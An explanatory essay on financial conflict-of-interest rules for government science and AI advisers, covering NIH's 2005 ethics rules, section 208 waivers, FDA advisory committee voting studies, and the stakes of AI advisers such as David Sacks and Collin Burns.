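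The new rule took effect on 3 February 2005. Raynard Kington, NIH's deputy director, explained it in The Washington Fax's *Bad Information Makes Implementing New NIH Conflict Of Interest Regs Harder* (2005). Staff could not work for drug or biotechnology companies, universities with NIH grants, health care providers, insurers, or professional and trade associations. The ban covered consulting, unpaid jobs, and most paid talks and articles. The exceptions Kington listed included treating patients, teaching some courses and editing journals.

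Under the rule, the 6,000 to 7,000 employees who already filed yearly financial reports could no longer own shares in companies that NIH's work substantially affected, mostly drug and biotechnology companies. Most other employees could hold up to $15,000. Everyone could keep diversified mutual funds and shares that came from their own or a spouse's job at such a company.

The ban on shares was stricter than anything Penn had imposed on Wilson. It also went well beyond the problem that had prompted it, since NIH (2006) later described the allegations as mostly about its employees' outside work for the drug industry. Selling all their shares would not have stopped employees from taking secret consulting fees, and an employee with a few thousand dollars in a drug company might never have made a decision that affected it.

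### The staff's objections

The Assembly of Scientists, which represented researchers in NIH's own laboratories, argued that the restrictions on shares would make it harder to recruit the best people. *Opposition Among NIH Scientists to New Agency Conflict-of-Interest Guidelines Continues*, a March 2005 article in California Healthline, reported that some senior scientists also predicted lasting damage to NIH's ability to keep its staff. The assembly proposed its own version of the rules and hired a law firm, which filed a petition in a federal appeals court to preserve the option to sue.

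Representatives Chris Van Hollen and Tom Davis asked NIH to suspend the rule for 90 days. Van Hollen's district included NIH's campus, and an aide said his office had received dozens of letters, most of them opposed to the forced sales.

The objection about fairness was at least as strong, because whether employees had to sell everything depended on whether they filed a financial report, not on whether they made decisions about a company. Kington conceded that some people filed for reasons unrelated to a possible conflict, and said NIH was trying to move them into the less restricted group. The Washington Fax also complained that HHS officials, not NIH officials, were making the decisions. NIH could not move a scientist to other work instead of making that person sell.

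The rules were also stricter for NIH's scientists than for those at universities. A professor with an NIH grant could report a large shareholding and keep it if the university agreed, while a scientist doing similar work in an NIH laboratory might have to sell a holding worth $500. NIH had good reason to be stricter with officials who awarded grants or set policy, because their decisions could affect many companies, but it had much less reason to be stricter with laboratory researchers who had no such power.

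Elias Zerhouni, NIH's director, told a Senate subcommittee in April that the requirement to sell shares might have a "deleterious impact" and that NIH was reconsidering it.

### What the August rule kept

HHS issued the final rule at the end of August 2005. It kept the ban on consulting for industry but dropped most of the restrictions on shares. According to MDedge, only about 200 senior officials with decision-making authority, and their families, had to sell shares, and they could keep up to $15,000 in any one company. They had until 30 January 2006 to sell the rest.

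| | February 2005 | August 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting for drug and biotechnology companies | Banned for all staff | Still banned for all staff |
| Shares held by about 200 senior officials | None allowed | Up to $15,000 in each company |
| Shares held by about 6,000 others who filed reports | None allowed | No general duty to sell, but more disclosure |

The change meant that about 97 per cent fewer people had to sell shares. It also tied the restriction to a person's power over decisions, which addressed much of the complaint about fairness. A senior official could still hold $15,000 in each of several companies, so the limit did more to reduce the temptation from any one company than to reduce the official's total stake in the industry.

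### Did people leave?

The best-known researcher to leave was Lance Liotta of the National Cancer Institute. The Cancer Letter reported that the institute's director cited Liotta when telling senators that the rules were hurting recruitment and retention. One departure is weak evidence of this, since scientists leave for many reasons.

NIH had promised to measure the effect, and an outside firm surveyed its employees in 2006. Government Executive's *Will NIH Researchers Bolt?* (2006) reported that nearly 40 per cent of the scientists doing hands-on research were considering leaving, compared with 18 per cent of all NIH scientists. Scientists who mainly managed grants had fewer opportunities to consult, which may explain part of the gap.

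Kington told reporters the results were unclear because they combined people who were looking for another job with people who were only thinking about it. Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH employees express dissatisfaction with new rules* (2006) reports that a third of the scientists expected the rules to harm NIH's ability to do its work, and that most thought NIH could have enforced the old rules better instead of tightening them. Better enforcement would have dealt with the payments that staff had hidden, but not with large payments they had properly reported.

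The Scientist's *Ethics rules may hurt NIH staffing* reported that 73 per cent of the 8,000 employees surveyed expected the rules to improve NIH's public credibility. More than half expected the rules to harm recruitment and retention, but more than three-quarters thought the effect on their own careers would be neutral or positive. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at NIH, accepted the need for rules but thought a total ban on consulting went far beyond preventing conflicts of interest.

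Zerhouni decided not to change the rules. In California Healthline's *NIH Ethics Rules Affect Retention*, Kington said that NIH would argue for changes if it found objective evidence that it was losing good people, but "we're not there yet".

The discontent lasted until at least the winter of 2008 to 2009, when 80 per cent of the NIH research faculty who replied to a survey thought the rules were too restrictive and 77 per cent thought they hindered NIH's mission. Forty-five per cent thought the rules had helped public trust. These figures measure opinion, not how many people resigned or turned down jobs at NIH.

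Both surveys also came after NIH had dropped most of its restrictions on shares. The scientists were reacting mainly to the consulting ban, which cost some of them a regular source of income. NIH didn't keep the broad ban on shares long enough to learn how many people would have left because of it.

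## Federal science committees: private filing, recusal and waivers

NIH's 2005 bans applied to its own staff. Most of the scientists on federal advisory committees work elsewhere and meet for a few days a year. They usually serve as special government employees, who work for the government for no more than 130 days in a year, with or without pay. They report their finances confidentially to the agency they advise, and a criminal law determines which discussions they must stay out of.

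### The criminal law and its two waivers

In 1962 Congress passed the statute usually known as section 208. Its current wording, in the United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), makes it a crime for a federal official to take part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which the official knowingly has a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The official must also count the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an employer, and anyone the official is negotiating with for a job.

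The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) adds that the matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest. The size of the gain or loss makes no difference at this stage. Unless an exemption applies, a committee member with an affected interest has to recuse themselves, sell the interest or get a waiver.

There are two kinds of individual waiver. For the first, the person who appointed the official must decide in writing, before the official acts, that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the official's work. The White House later applied this test to David Sacks, its adviser on AI. Congress added the second in 1989 for special government employees on advisory committees. The person who appointed the member must certify that the need for the member's services outweighs the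 potential for a conflict of interest.

The second test is much easier for a founder to pass. A biologist with $30 million of shares in a gene-splicing company could hardly call the interest insubstantial, but an agency that had already chosen the biologist could still decide that its own need for the biologist's knowledge outweighed the potential conflict of interest.

Anyone can request either kind of waiver, although the agency may withhold some details. The member's financial report stays private. An outsider can therefore learn about a conflict the agency waived, but not about shares it thought too small or too remote to need a waiver.

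### Independent experts and industry representatives

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs the committees. It requires balanced membership and gives the public a chance to speak at meetings. To achieve balance, an agency may appoint some members to represent an industry or another group. A member who serves only as a representative is not a special government employee, so section 208 does not apply. The government expects representatives to argue for their group's side rather than give the independent judgment it expects from special government employees.

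In practice the labels overlap. ACUS's *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989), a study for a federal body that works on administrative procedure, warned of "significant semantic problems" in discussing the rules. Some FDA committees have industry representatives who are formally special government employees but cannot vote. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014), an industry representative may discuss a company's new lens implant while working for a competitor and owning its stock. A consumer representative on the same panel who owns $30,000 of stock in the lens maker needs a waiver.

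The difference is reasonable if everyone in the room knows whom the industry representative speaks for. The arrangement works less well when a founder sits as an independent expert, because the other members may not know about the founder's shares.

### How a general safety rule can escape the restrictions

Section 208 covers only "particular matters". The regulations are strictest for decisions on one company's application. A rule for an identifiable group of companies, such as meat packers, is also a particular matter, but committee members can own more stock and still take part. A broad policy that affects a large and diverse group, such as safety regulations for every employer in the country, is not a particular matter.

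The table shows the limits in the 2009 edition of the regulations. The limits apply to the combined holdings of the member and the member's spouse and minor children.

| What the committee is considering | Listed shares a member may own and still take part |
|---|---|
| An application from one company | Up to $15,000 in the companies involved |
| A rule for an identifiable group of companies | Up to $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all of them |
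| A broad policy for a large and diverse group | Any amount |

Suppose these limits had applied to the RAC, and a member owned $20,000 of listed shares in a gene-splicing company. If the company asked the committee to review its plans for large-scale production, the member would have to recuse themselves or get a waiver. If the committee were revising the containment rules for all gene-splicing laboratories, the member could vote. The rule change might affect the shares more than the production review, since it could slow everything the company did.

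The rules are even more lenient about a member's job. Special government employees on advisory committees can help write a general rule that affects their employer, as long as it does not affect that employer differently from the others it covers. In the regulations' example, a chemist at a drug company developing an AIDS vaccine may advise on standards for AIDS vaccine trials. This exemption does not cover stock in the employer. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Training for Special Government Employees*, it also excludes independent contractors, including some consultants.

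The NIH guidelines would probably count as a particular matter, because they resemble the rule for meat packers more than a policy for every employer. Someone with a stake as large as Herbert Boyer's $37 million in Genentech would then need a waiver to vote on them. The founder of an unlisted company might need one even for a stake of $8,000, because the exemptions for small shareholdings cover only publicly traded stock. Section 208 is stricter here than the 1995 disclosure rule for university grants, which let researchers leave out a stake that small.

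There is a practical reason to be more lenient when experts advise on general rules. Almost every expert works for someone whom a broad policy will affect, so an agency that excluded them all would have almost nobody left to ask. A decision on one company's product also gives an adviser a more obvious chance to favour that company. But an adviser who owns shares can lose as much money from a general rule as from a decision about a single company.

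### The 1992 petition to publish RAC members' finances

RAC members filed their financial information with the NIH office that ran the committee, and NIH did not publish it. In 1992 the Foundation on Economic Trends, led by Jeremy Rifkin, a prominent critic of genetic engineering, petitioned NIH to make members disclose relevant conflicts publicly. It argued that existing laws were not enough to prevent conflicts of interest, or the appearance of them. The petition went to NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, who had led the heart researchers' ban on shares in 1989.

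According to the Pink Sheet, it cited James Watson and Gerard McGarrity. Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, had recently resigned as head of NIH's genome centre after questions about his holdings in several biotechnology firms. McGarrity, who had chaired the RAC, left the committee in January 1992 and became vice president for development at Genetic Therapy Inc., whose research included recombinant DNA.

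McGarrity replied in a letter to Healy on 28 May that he had tried to change careers "in a totally open and honest manner" and had followed the spirit and the letter of the rules. The RAC discussed the petition on 2 June but took no formal position.

Neither case was a strong argument for publishing RAC members' shares. Watson ran an NIH centre, so a rule for the RAC would not have covered him in that post. The question about McGarrity concerned a new job, which a list of shareholdings would not have revealed. Section 208 does cover job negotiations, so if McGarrity was still on the committee when the talks began, he had to stay out of any particular matter that would affect the company. The Pink Sheet does not report when the talks began or whether he recused himself from anything, and it gives no evidence that he broke a rule.

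A better argument for the foundation's position was that in 1981 RAC members with company ties had helped decide whether the safety rules should become voluntary, and the public had no way to check what they owned. Publication would at least have let outsiders compare members' holdings with their advice. A bill from Senator John Glenn, also before Congress in 1992, would have required members of all federal advisory committees to file financial statements, but those would have been confidential too.

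### The National Academies' panel on engineered crops

The National Academies are a private body, so scientists on their panels are not special government employees, even when the government relies on their reports. In 1997 Congress amended the Federal Advisory Committee Act to set separate rules for these panels. Federal agencies may not use a panel's advice if a member has a relevant conflict of interest, unless the academies find the conflict unavoidable and disclose it promptly and publicly.

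The academies' 2016 report on genetically engineered crops stated that its committee had identified no conflicts of interest, although six of the 20 members had financial ties by Krimsky and Schwab's criteria. Five of the six had company research funding and five had patents or patent applications, so four had both. Krimsky and Schwab searched journal articles, CVs, patent records and news reports, mainly covering 2012 to 2016.

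The study found no member who owned shares in a relevant company, but this is weak evidence that nobody did, because the study could not examine personal investments. Many of the patents it lists belonged to universities or research foundations, which may or may not have been paying the inventors royalties.

The academies rejected the criticism, saying that the members had complied with the academies' policy and that the study had used its own definition of a conflict. Nestle (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among National Academies’ GMO committee members*, accused them of being in denial and paraphrased their answer as "we did everything right and this is a witch hunt". Nestle thought they should have disclosed the ties.

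The academies counted only investments above $10,000 and asked about current interests, while Krimsky and Schwab set no minimum and looked back three years. These different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Krimsky and Schwab thought that five of the six members also had conflicts under the academies' own standard, because they had patents or company funding while they served. The academies kept members' financial forms confidential, so outsiders could not check the academies' reasons for finding no conflicts.

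The six members were also the committee's only experts in several fields, including plant biotechnology, plant breeding and weed science. Rather than remove them, the academies could have declared the conflicts unavoidable and made them public, as the 1997 law allowed. Krimsky disclosed that he was an unpaid board member of the Council for Responsible Genetics, and Schwab disclosed working for Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group opposed to engineered crops. Readers can give their account less weight because of these interests, but the patents and funding are in public records.

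The study did not test whether the ties had affected the report. The panel made decisions by consensus, so there were no individual votes to compare.

### Do financial ties change votes?

FDA drug committees vote, and the transcripts of their meetings include members' financial ties and votes. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, which had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure.

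At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a financial tie. Committee members recused themselves only 22 times, or in about 1 per cent of their appearances at meetings. Where the transcripts gave details, investments made up 30 per cent of committee members' ties, second only to consulting. Of the investments with a stated value, 30 per cent were worth more than $25,000.

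To see whether ties affected votes, the researchers chose one yes-or-no question about a drug from each of 76 meetings and recounted the votes without those of anyone who had a tie. The result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and no different at 4, but the winning side never changed. At the other meetings, nobody with a tie had voted.

They then compared members who had judged the same drug, since members with ties might have attended more meetings about good drugs. Members with a tie to any affected company were about 10 per cent more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues without one, and members with a tie to a competitor were 20 per cent more likely. Ties to the drug's own maker had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings were suitable for that comparison.

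The result for competitors is odd if money explains the votes, since a competitor's shareholder would normally gain from a rejection. In a second test, the researchers simulated how members with competitor ties would have voted if they had favoured each drug at the same rate as colleagues without ties. The simulation averaged about 29.5 votes in favour, but the members actually cast 36. The researchers suggested that any tie might be a sign of a friendlier attitude to industry, and that the FDA might already have screened out the most serious conflicts.

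The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that FDA supporters took the study as proof that the agency's conflict-of-interest policies were working. The study does suggest that ties rarely decided a vote on a single product. But the result was different in 2005, just after the study period, when a committee considered whether three related painkillers were safe enough to stay on the market. Members who had consulted for the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without ties. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three.

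The FDA did not classify that meeting as being about a specific product, and its 2002 policy required members to disclose the type and value of their ties only at product meetings. Yet members declared ties more often at general meetings, in 34 per cent of appearances compared with 23 per cent at product meetings. The transcripts gave no details for 60 per cent of the ties at general meetings, compared with 14 per cent at product meetings.

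Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used a much larger sample: 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. The study separated members with ties only to the drug's maker from members with ties to both the maker and its competitors. It reported odds ratios, which compare the odds that a member with ties votes for the drug with the odds for a member without ties. The last column of the table converts these ratios into percentages, assuming a member without ties has an even chance of voting for the drug.

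| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a favourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| The maker and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Only the maker | 1.49 | 60% |
| Advisory board member only for the maker | 4.97 | 83% |

The small difference for members with ties to several companies could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences probably are not. A tie to one company therefore seems to matter more than ties to several, perhaps because competing interests partly cancel out. As with the doctors who wrote about calcium channel antagonists, members may also have held their opinions before they formed the ties.

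Pham-Kanter's result suggests that a founder with shares in one biotechnology company deserves more concern than a consultant to five, at least when a committee is judging one company's product. The result may not apply to a general safety rule. A member who holds shares in two competing drug companies has opposing interests when the committee votes on one company's drug, but a costly rule for all gene-splicing companies could reduce the value of both holdings. Neither study tested votes on such rules.

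Both studies relied on the ties that members reported, and the FDA refused Lurie's team access to the financial forms. Some influences also fall outside section 208. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 per cent of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies helped to fund. At about 11 per cent, the group's donors included the maker of the drug under review.

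The FDA treats such a tie as a problem of appearance, not as a conflict that requires recusal. It can authorise the member to take part under a separate procedure, which it uses at 27 per cent of meetings. It posts formal conflict-of-interest waivers but has never posted these authorisations. A representative who leads a group that depends on donations has a reason to care about the donor, even though the money is not personal income. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the donations changed votes.

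### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on who should receive which vaccines. Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccine policy, said the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines. Recusal or divestment could have dealt with individual conflicts, but Kennedy also dismissed members who had declared no ties.

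The published figures did not support Kennedy's claim that conflicts were widespread by then, though they had been common in 2000. In August 2025 Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that the share of the committee's members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. At the 2024 rate, about one member of a 17-person committee would have declared a conflict.

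These figures also depend on what members declared, and a low rate does not prove that the committee's advice was sound. A change in the advice after the dismissal would not show that company ties had biased the old members. Kennedy chose all of their replacements, and the new members' opinions about vaccines could explain the change just as well.

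## Government AI advisers with stakes in AI companies

David Sacks advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. The White House gave him written permission to advise while keeping shares in those industries. Collin Burns, a researcher who reportedly gave up shares in the AI company Anthropic to run the government's AI testing centre, held the job for four days. Both jobs came under section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law that also applies to scientists on federal committees.

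### What Sacks sold and what he kept

Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm, and remained a partner while he worked at the White House. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited press reports that the job had been scaled back because Sacks did not want to divest from Craft or become a full-time official. He instead became a special government employee and said he would split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley. If those reports are right, the ethics rules led to a reduced role for Sacks but did not make him give up his stake in Craft.

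Before he joined the government, he and Craft owned Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, and he held stock in Coinbase and Robinhood, where people trade them. He and the firm sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of which was his own, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2025, Axios (2025) reported that a second White House memo indicated he was also selling his holdings in the developers of the largest AI models and in the companies that run the biggest data centres.

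| | Sold | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto | More than $200 million, with Craft | Stakes in unlisted companies, including BitGo and Lightning Labs |
| AI | Holdings including Amazon, Meta and xAI | More than 400 investments in companies with ties to AI, with Craft |

The figure of more than 400 comes from Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, gives a more exact count in *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), citing a New York Times analysis that found 708 technology investments, 449 of them in AI. Like Krimsky's count of biologists with company ties, this one depends on a definition, in this case of an AI investment, because a great many software companies used AI in some way by 2025. The count also doesn't show whether the stakes were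 worth $10,000 each or $1 million.

### A small share of a large fortune

The White House explained its reasoning most clearly in the crypto waiver of 5 March 2025. Sacks's remaining stakes in private crypto companies were less than 3.8 per cent of his investment assets, including about 2.5 per cent in BitGo and about 1.1 per cent in Lightning Labs. The White House acknowledged that his work could affect the value of these stakes, but concluded that they were "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of his services, which is the legal test for this kind of waiver.

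The total value of Sacks's investments was not public, so the public could not tell how much his 3.8 per cent was worth. Michigan Public describes him as a billionaire. For someone with $1 billion in investments, 3.8 per cent would be $38 million, slightly more than Herbert Boyer's stake in Genentech was worth at the end of 1980. That is 760 times the $50,000 limit on listed shares under the standard exemption for an adviser working on a rule for one industry.

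The White House's approach has some merit. A professor with $50,000 of their $500,000 in savings in one company would probably worry more about that company than a billionaire would about $38 million. But a test based on percentages lets richer advisers keep larger stakes, and the percentage reflects only what the shares were worth when they were valued.

The waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. This phrase refers to rules for the whole industry, and federal ethics law already treats work on such rules more leniently than decisions about one named company.

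Warren asked the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules across the executive branch, whether it had supported the waiver. The White House had to consult the office but made the decision itself, and Trump had dismissed the office's director a month earlier. Warren also asked for the total value of Sacks's investments and for his confidential financial disclosure form, without which nobody outside the government could check the 3.8 per cent figure.

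### Counting to 130 days

On 17 September 2025, in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), five senators and three members of the House asked Sacks whether he had exceeded the yearly 130-day limit for special government employees. By their count, it was the administration's 167th business day. Sacks would have had to work nearly four out of every five business days to pass the limit by then.

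His plan to split his time equally would have fitted the 130-day limit almost exactly, since a year has about 260 weekdays. But the ethics office counts any day on which an employee does more than trivial government work, wherever he is, so a day at Craft's office that included a couple of White House meetings would use up one of the 130. That is why the lawmakers asked about meetings and emails in Silicon Valley. The White House said it counted the days he worked as AI and crypto adviser, but the number was not public.

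The lighter rules apply only to people who stay within the limit. A special government employee can draw a salary from a private firm for time spent on government work, which a regular employee generally cannot do. Congress allowed this so that agencies could borrow experts for short periods, and the exception is harder to justify for someone shaping national policy every week. The lawmakers' letter did not establish that Sacks had exceeded the limit.

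Senator Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury had meanwhile introduced a bill that, according to Warren's office (2025), would have required the ethics office to agree to Sacks's waivers, barred him from more decisions that affected his investments, and made his financial disclosure public. Publishing the disclosure would probably have been the most useful of these changes. Requiring the ethics office's agreement is a weaker protection if the president can dismiss the office's director.

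### Did the holdings shape his advice?

Sacks consistently argued for lighter regulation. He co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for removing "onerous regulation", and helped shape a December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The Revolving Door Project says in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that he also negotiated a deal to let the United Arab Emirates buy 500,000 American AI chips.

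Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. The comparison fairly describes their legal effect, since a valid waiver permits conduct that would otherwise break a criminal law. Clark also said the waivers were meant to let Sacks profit from his position, but the published documents do not prove that motive.

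Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments at a substantial loss to his net worth, and that "it's actually cost me a lot of money to serve". This is plausible, because he would have missed any later rise in the shares and may also have paid tax that a regular official could have postponed. Federal tax law lets officials who have to sell shares defer tax on their gains if they reinvest in approved funds or government bonds, but it excludes special government employees such as Sacks. However, his reply did not address the investments he had kept, which were the subject of the question.

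He also said that the ethics office had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments. That is hard to reconcile with the crypto waiver, in which the White House waived "any conflict of interest" and described the decision as its own. The office may have agreed with the White House in private, and Warren had been trying to find out whether it did.

Some of his opponents thought the investments were not the main problem. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, who wanted a pause in the race to superintelligence, told NPR that "my bigger problem is his judgment". OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had all lobbied to override state AI laws, and many people in technology who advise no one also want those laws overridden. A dislike of regulation would explain his advice about as well as his shares would, as was also true of Paul Berg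 and Stanley Cohen in the recombinant DNA debate.

Selling shares in the biggest AI developers may also have left Sacks's interests one-sided instead of removing them. Craft's investments include Replit, a start-up that makes AI coding tools. Such companies buy access to other companies' models, so they benefit when models are cheap. In July 2026, when officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, Sacks argued that the push mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly". Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that some Chinese models cost 18 cents for an amount of text that costs about $4 on comparable American ones. His position therefore favored the kind of company he had kept over the kind whose shares he had sold.

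But a month earlier, Sacks had sided with the large developers. A new executive order asked them to submit advanced models for voluntary government review, with a review period of 30 days instead of the 90 in an earlier draft. According to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), he praised the change because developers could comply without delaying their releases. It is consistent to favor both lighter rules and more competition, and both also suit a venture capitalist's interests.

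### The president's science council

PYMNTS's *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair* reported that Sacks gave up the special adviser's job in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In Fox Business's *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, however, a senior White House adviser said Sacks would keep his AI and crypto duties. Trump's January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) had already made the special adviser a co-chair of the council, so the change may have been smaller than it sounded.

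Trump named 13 other PCAST members on 25 March. Almost all were current or former chief executives of large technology companies (Taylor, *White House Announces PCAST Members*, 2026). They included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the rival chipmaker AMD, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. Marc Andreessen's firm has at least 125 AI investments, including a stake in OpenAI. Jacob DeWitte, who runs a company developing small nuclear reactors, also stands to gain from AI's demand for electricity. Five members were worth a combined $874 billion, according to R&D World (2026).

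Section 208 covers independent experts but not industry representatives, and it is unclear which role the council's members fill. The order calls for "distinguished individuals and representatives from sectors outside of the Federal Government", which could describe either. In February 2026, members of Congress wrote to Sacks and his co-chair asking for more transparency about the council (Office of Representative Foushee, 2026).

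If Huang is an independent expert, he would need to recuse himself or get a waiver before advising on export rules for AI chips, but if he is a representative, he can argue freely for Nvidia's interests. Sacks would still be subject to the law he needed waivers from in his old job if he is an expert, but not if he is a representative.

If its members recused themselves, this council would have very little to do. They own stakes in the companies that make chips, run data centres, build models and supply power, so nearly any recommendation on AI would affect most of them. The White House seems to have wanted them for their positions in the industry, and it would be more honest to call them industry representatives.

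People are less likely to mistake Huang or Zuckerberg for a neutral expert. Readers of the council's reports already know that Huang runs Nvidia, while the public knew less about David Baltimore's company ties when he proposed making the recombinant DNA rules voluntary in 1981. The council also only advises. The bigger problem may be that so few members come from outside industry, which leaves hardly anyone to notice when a recommendation benefits the people making it. The law on advisory committees requires balanced membership, but the Revolving Door Project counts just one scientist among the 13 members.

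### Collin Burns's four days

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests the most capable AI models. President Biden's administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns to lead it. Burns had done research at OpenAI and, from December 2024, at Anthropic, so he knew how two of the companies the centre tests build their models.

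The former Anthropic researcher reportedly gave up shares in the company to take the job, and he was out four days after he started. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him asked to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department did not give that reason. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reported that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. In Mitchell's account, the researcher was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else.

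None of these statements mentions Burns's shares, and the government's dispute with Anthropic, his former employer, is a more likely explanation for his removal than a conflict of interest. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides were in court. That August, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary that many people thought the administration had removed Burns out of hostility to Anthropic, and asked for the specific justification (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

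Even without the shares, there were grounds for caution about Burns. He had friends and recent colleagues at Anthropic, he probably shared many of its views on safety, and he might have hoped to go back. Federal standards of conduct already address part of this problem. For a year after leaving a company, an official should normally stay out of specific matters involving it, unless the agency decides otherwise. Burns could have run the centre while a deputy handled Anthropic's models. This would have been awkward, because only a handful of companies make models at this level and much of the work is comparing them, but the arrangement would have ended a year after he left Anthropic.

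His case also shows that the cost of divestment can be one-sided. An official who sells shares usually cannot get them back, while the government can withdraw the job at any time. Suppose a researcher sells $2 million of shares in an unlisted AI company to take a government post, loses the post after four days, and the shares then double in value. The researcher has missed a $2 million gain. The next candidate will know this, and frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable models) pay many of their researchers partly in shares.

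An agency could reduce the risk by letting new officials recuse themselves first and sell their shares later. They would make no decisions about the company while they still owned the shares, and would not have to give them up for good before knowing whether the job was secure. In 2005, NIH gave its senior staff five months to sell.

The Commerce Department replaced Burns, who had come from Anthropic, with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Fall had no such tie to a frontier lab, but the change brought the centre little stability. He resigned after three months, and the director of the centre's parent agency took over temporarily, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

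Sacks kept hundreds of investments and stayed for 14 months, while Burns reportedly gave up his shares and lasted less than a week. The two jobs were different, and two cases cannot establish a pattern, but it is hard to argue that the White House applied the same financial standard to both men. It seems to have cared more about which company an adviser came from than about how much he still owned.

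### Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

The British government had faced a similar choice in 2023, when it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whose stakes had included Anthropic, to chair its new taskforce on advanced AI. He divested stakes in AI companies when he took the role. Unlike Burns, he kept the job, and the taskforce grew into what is now the AI Security Institute.

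Shareholders do not always want looser rules. Two months before his appointment, while he still held his investments, Hogarth argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to build superhuman AI. An investor with stakes in many start-ups might gain if regulators restrained only the largest developers, but the simplest explanation is that he was worried about where the race would lead.

Article 68 of the European Union's AI Act requires members of the scientific panel that advises on general-purpose AI models to be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. Each member must also draw up a declaration of interests, which is made public, unlike the form an American special government employee files. The stricter rule makes sense because the panel can alert regulators to a risk from a particular company's model, so a member with shares in that company or its closest competitor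 could gain or lose a good deal of money from a single warning. The article sets no figure for shareholdings, so someone still has to decide whether a small holding, such as a few hundred dollars of Google stock, compromises an expert's independence.

The United Nations relies more on disclosure. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, whose members serve as individuals and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The panel summarises research and does not make rules, so its work is less likely to affect the value of a member's shares. But many governments have few AI specialists of their own and may depend heavily on its summaries.

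### A government that owns part of OpenAI

All of these safeguards assume that the adviser has the financial interest and the government does not. In June 2026 Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* noted reports that senior Trump administration officials had discussed the government taking equity in major AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had floated the idea of the company voluntarily giving the government shares, reportedly 5 per cent.

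A decent argument for a public stake in AI companies is that if AI makes a few of them enormously valuable, taxpayers would get some of the gain, much as Harvard hoped to benefit from Mark Ptashne's company in 1980. Harvard's professors feared that the university would favour a company it partly owned. The same objection applies to the federal government, which has far more ways to favour OpenAI. It tests the company's models, buys its products, decides which chips its competitors can export, and might one day have to order it to stop a release.

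If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $50 billion. A safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $5 billion on paper. The government cannot recuse itself from regulating AI, and section 208 would not require any official to step aside, because none would personally lose money.

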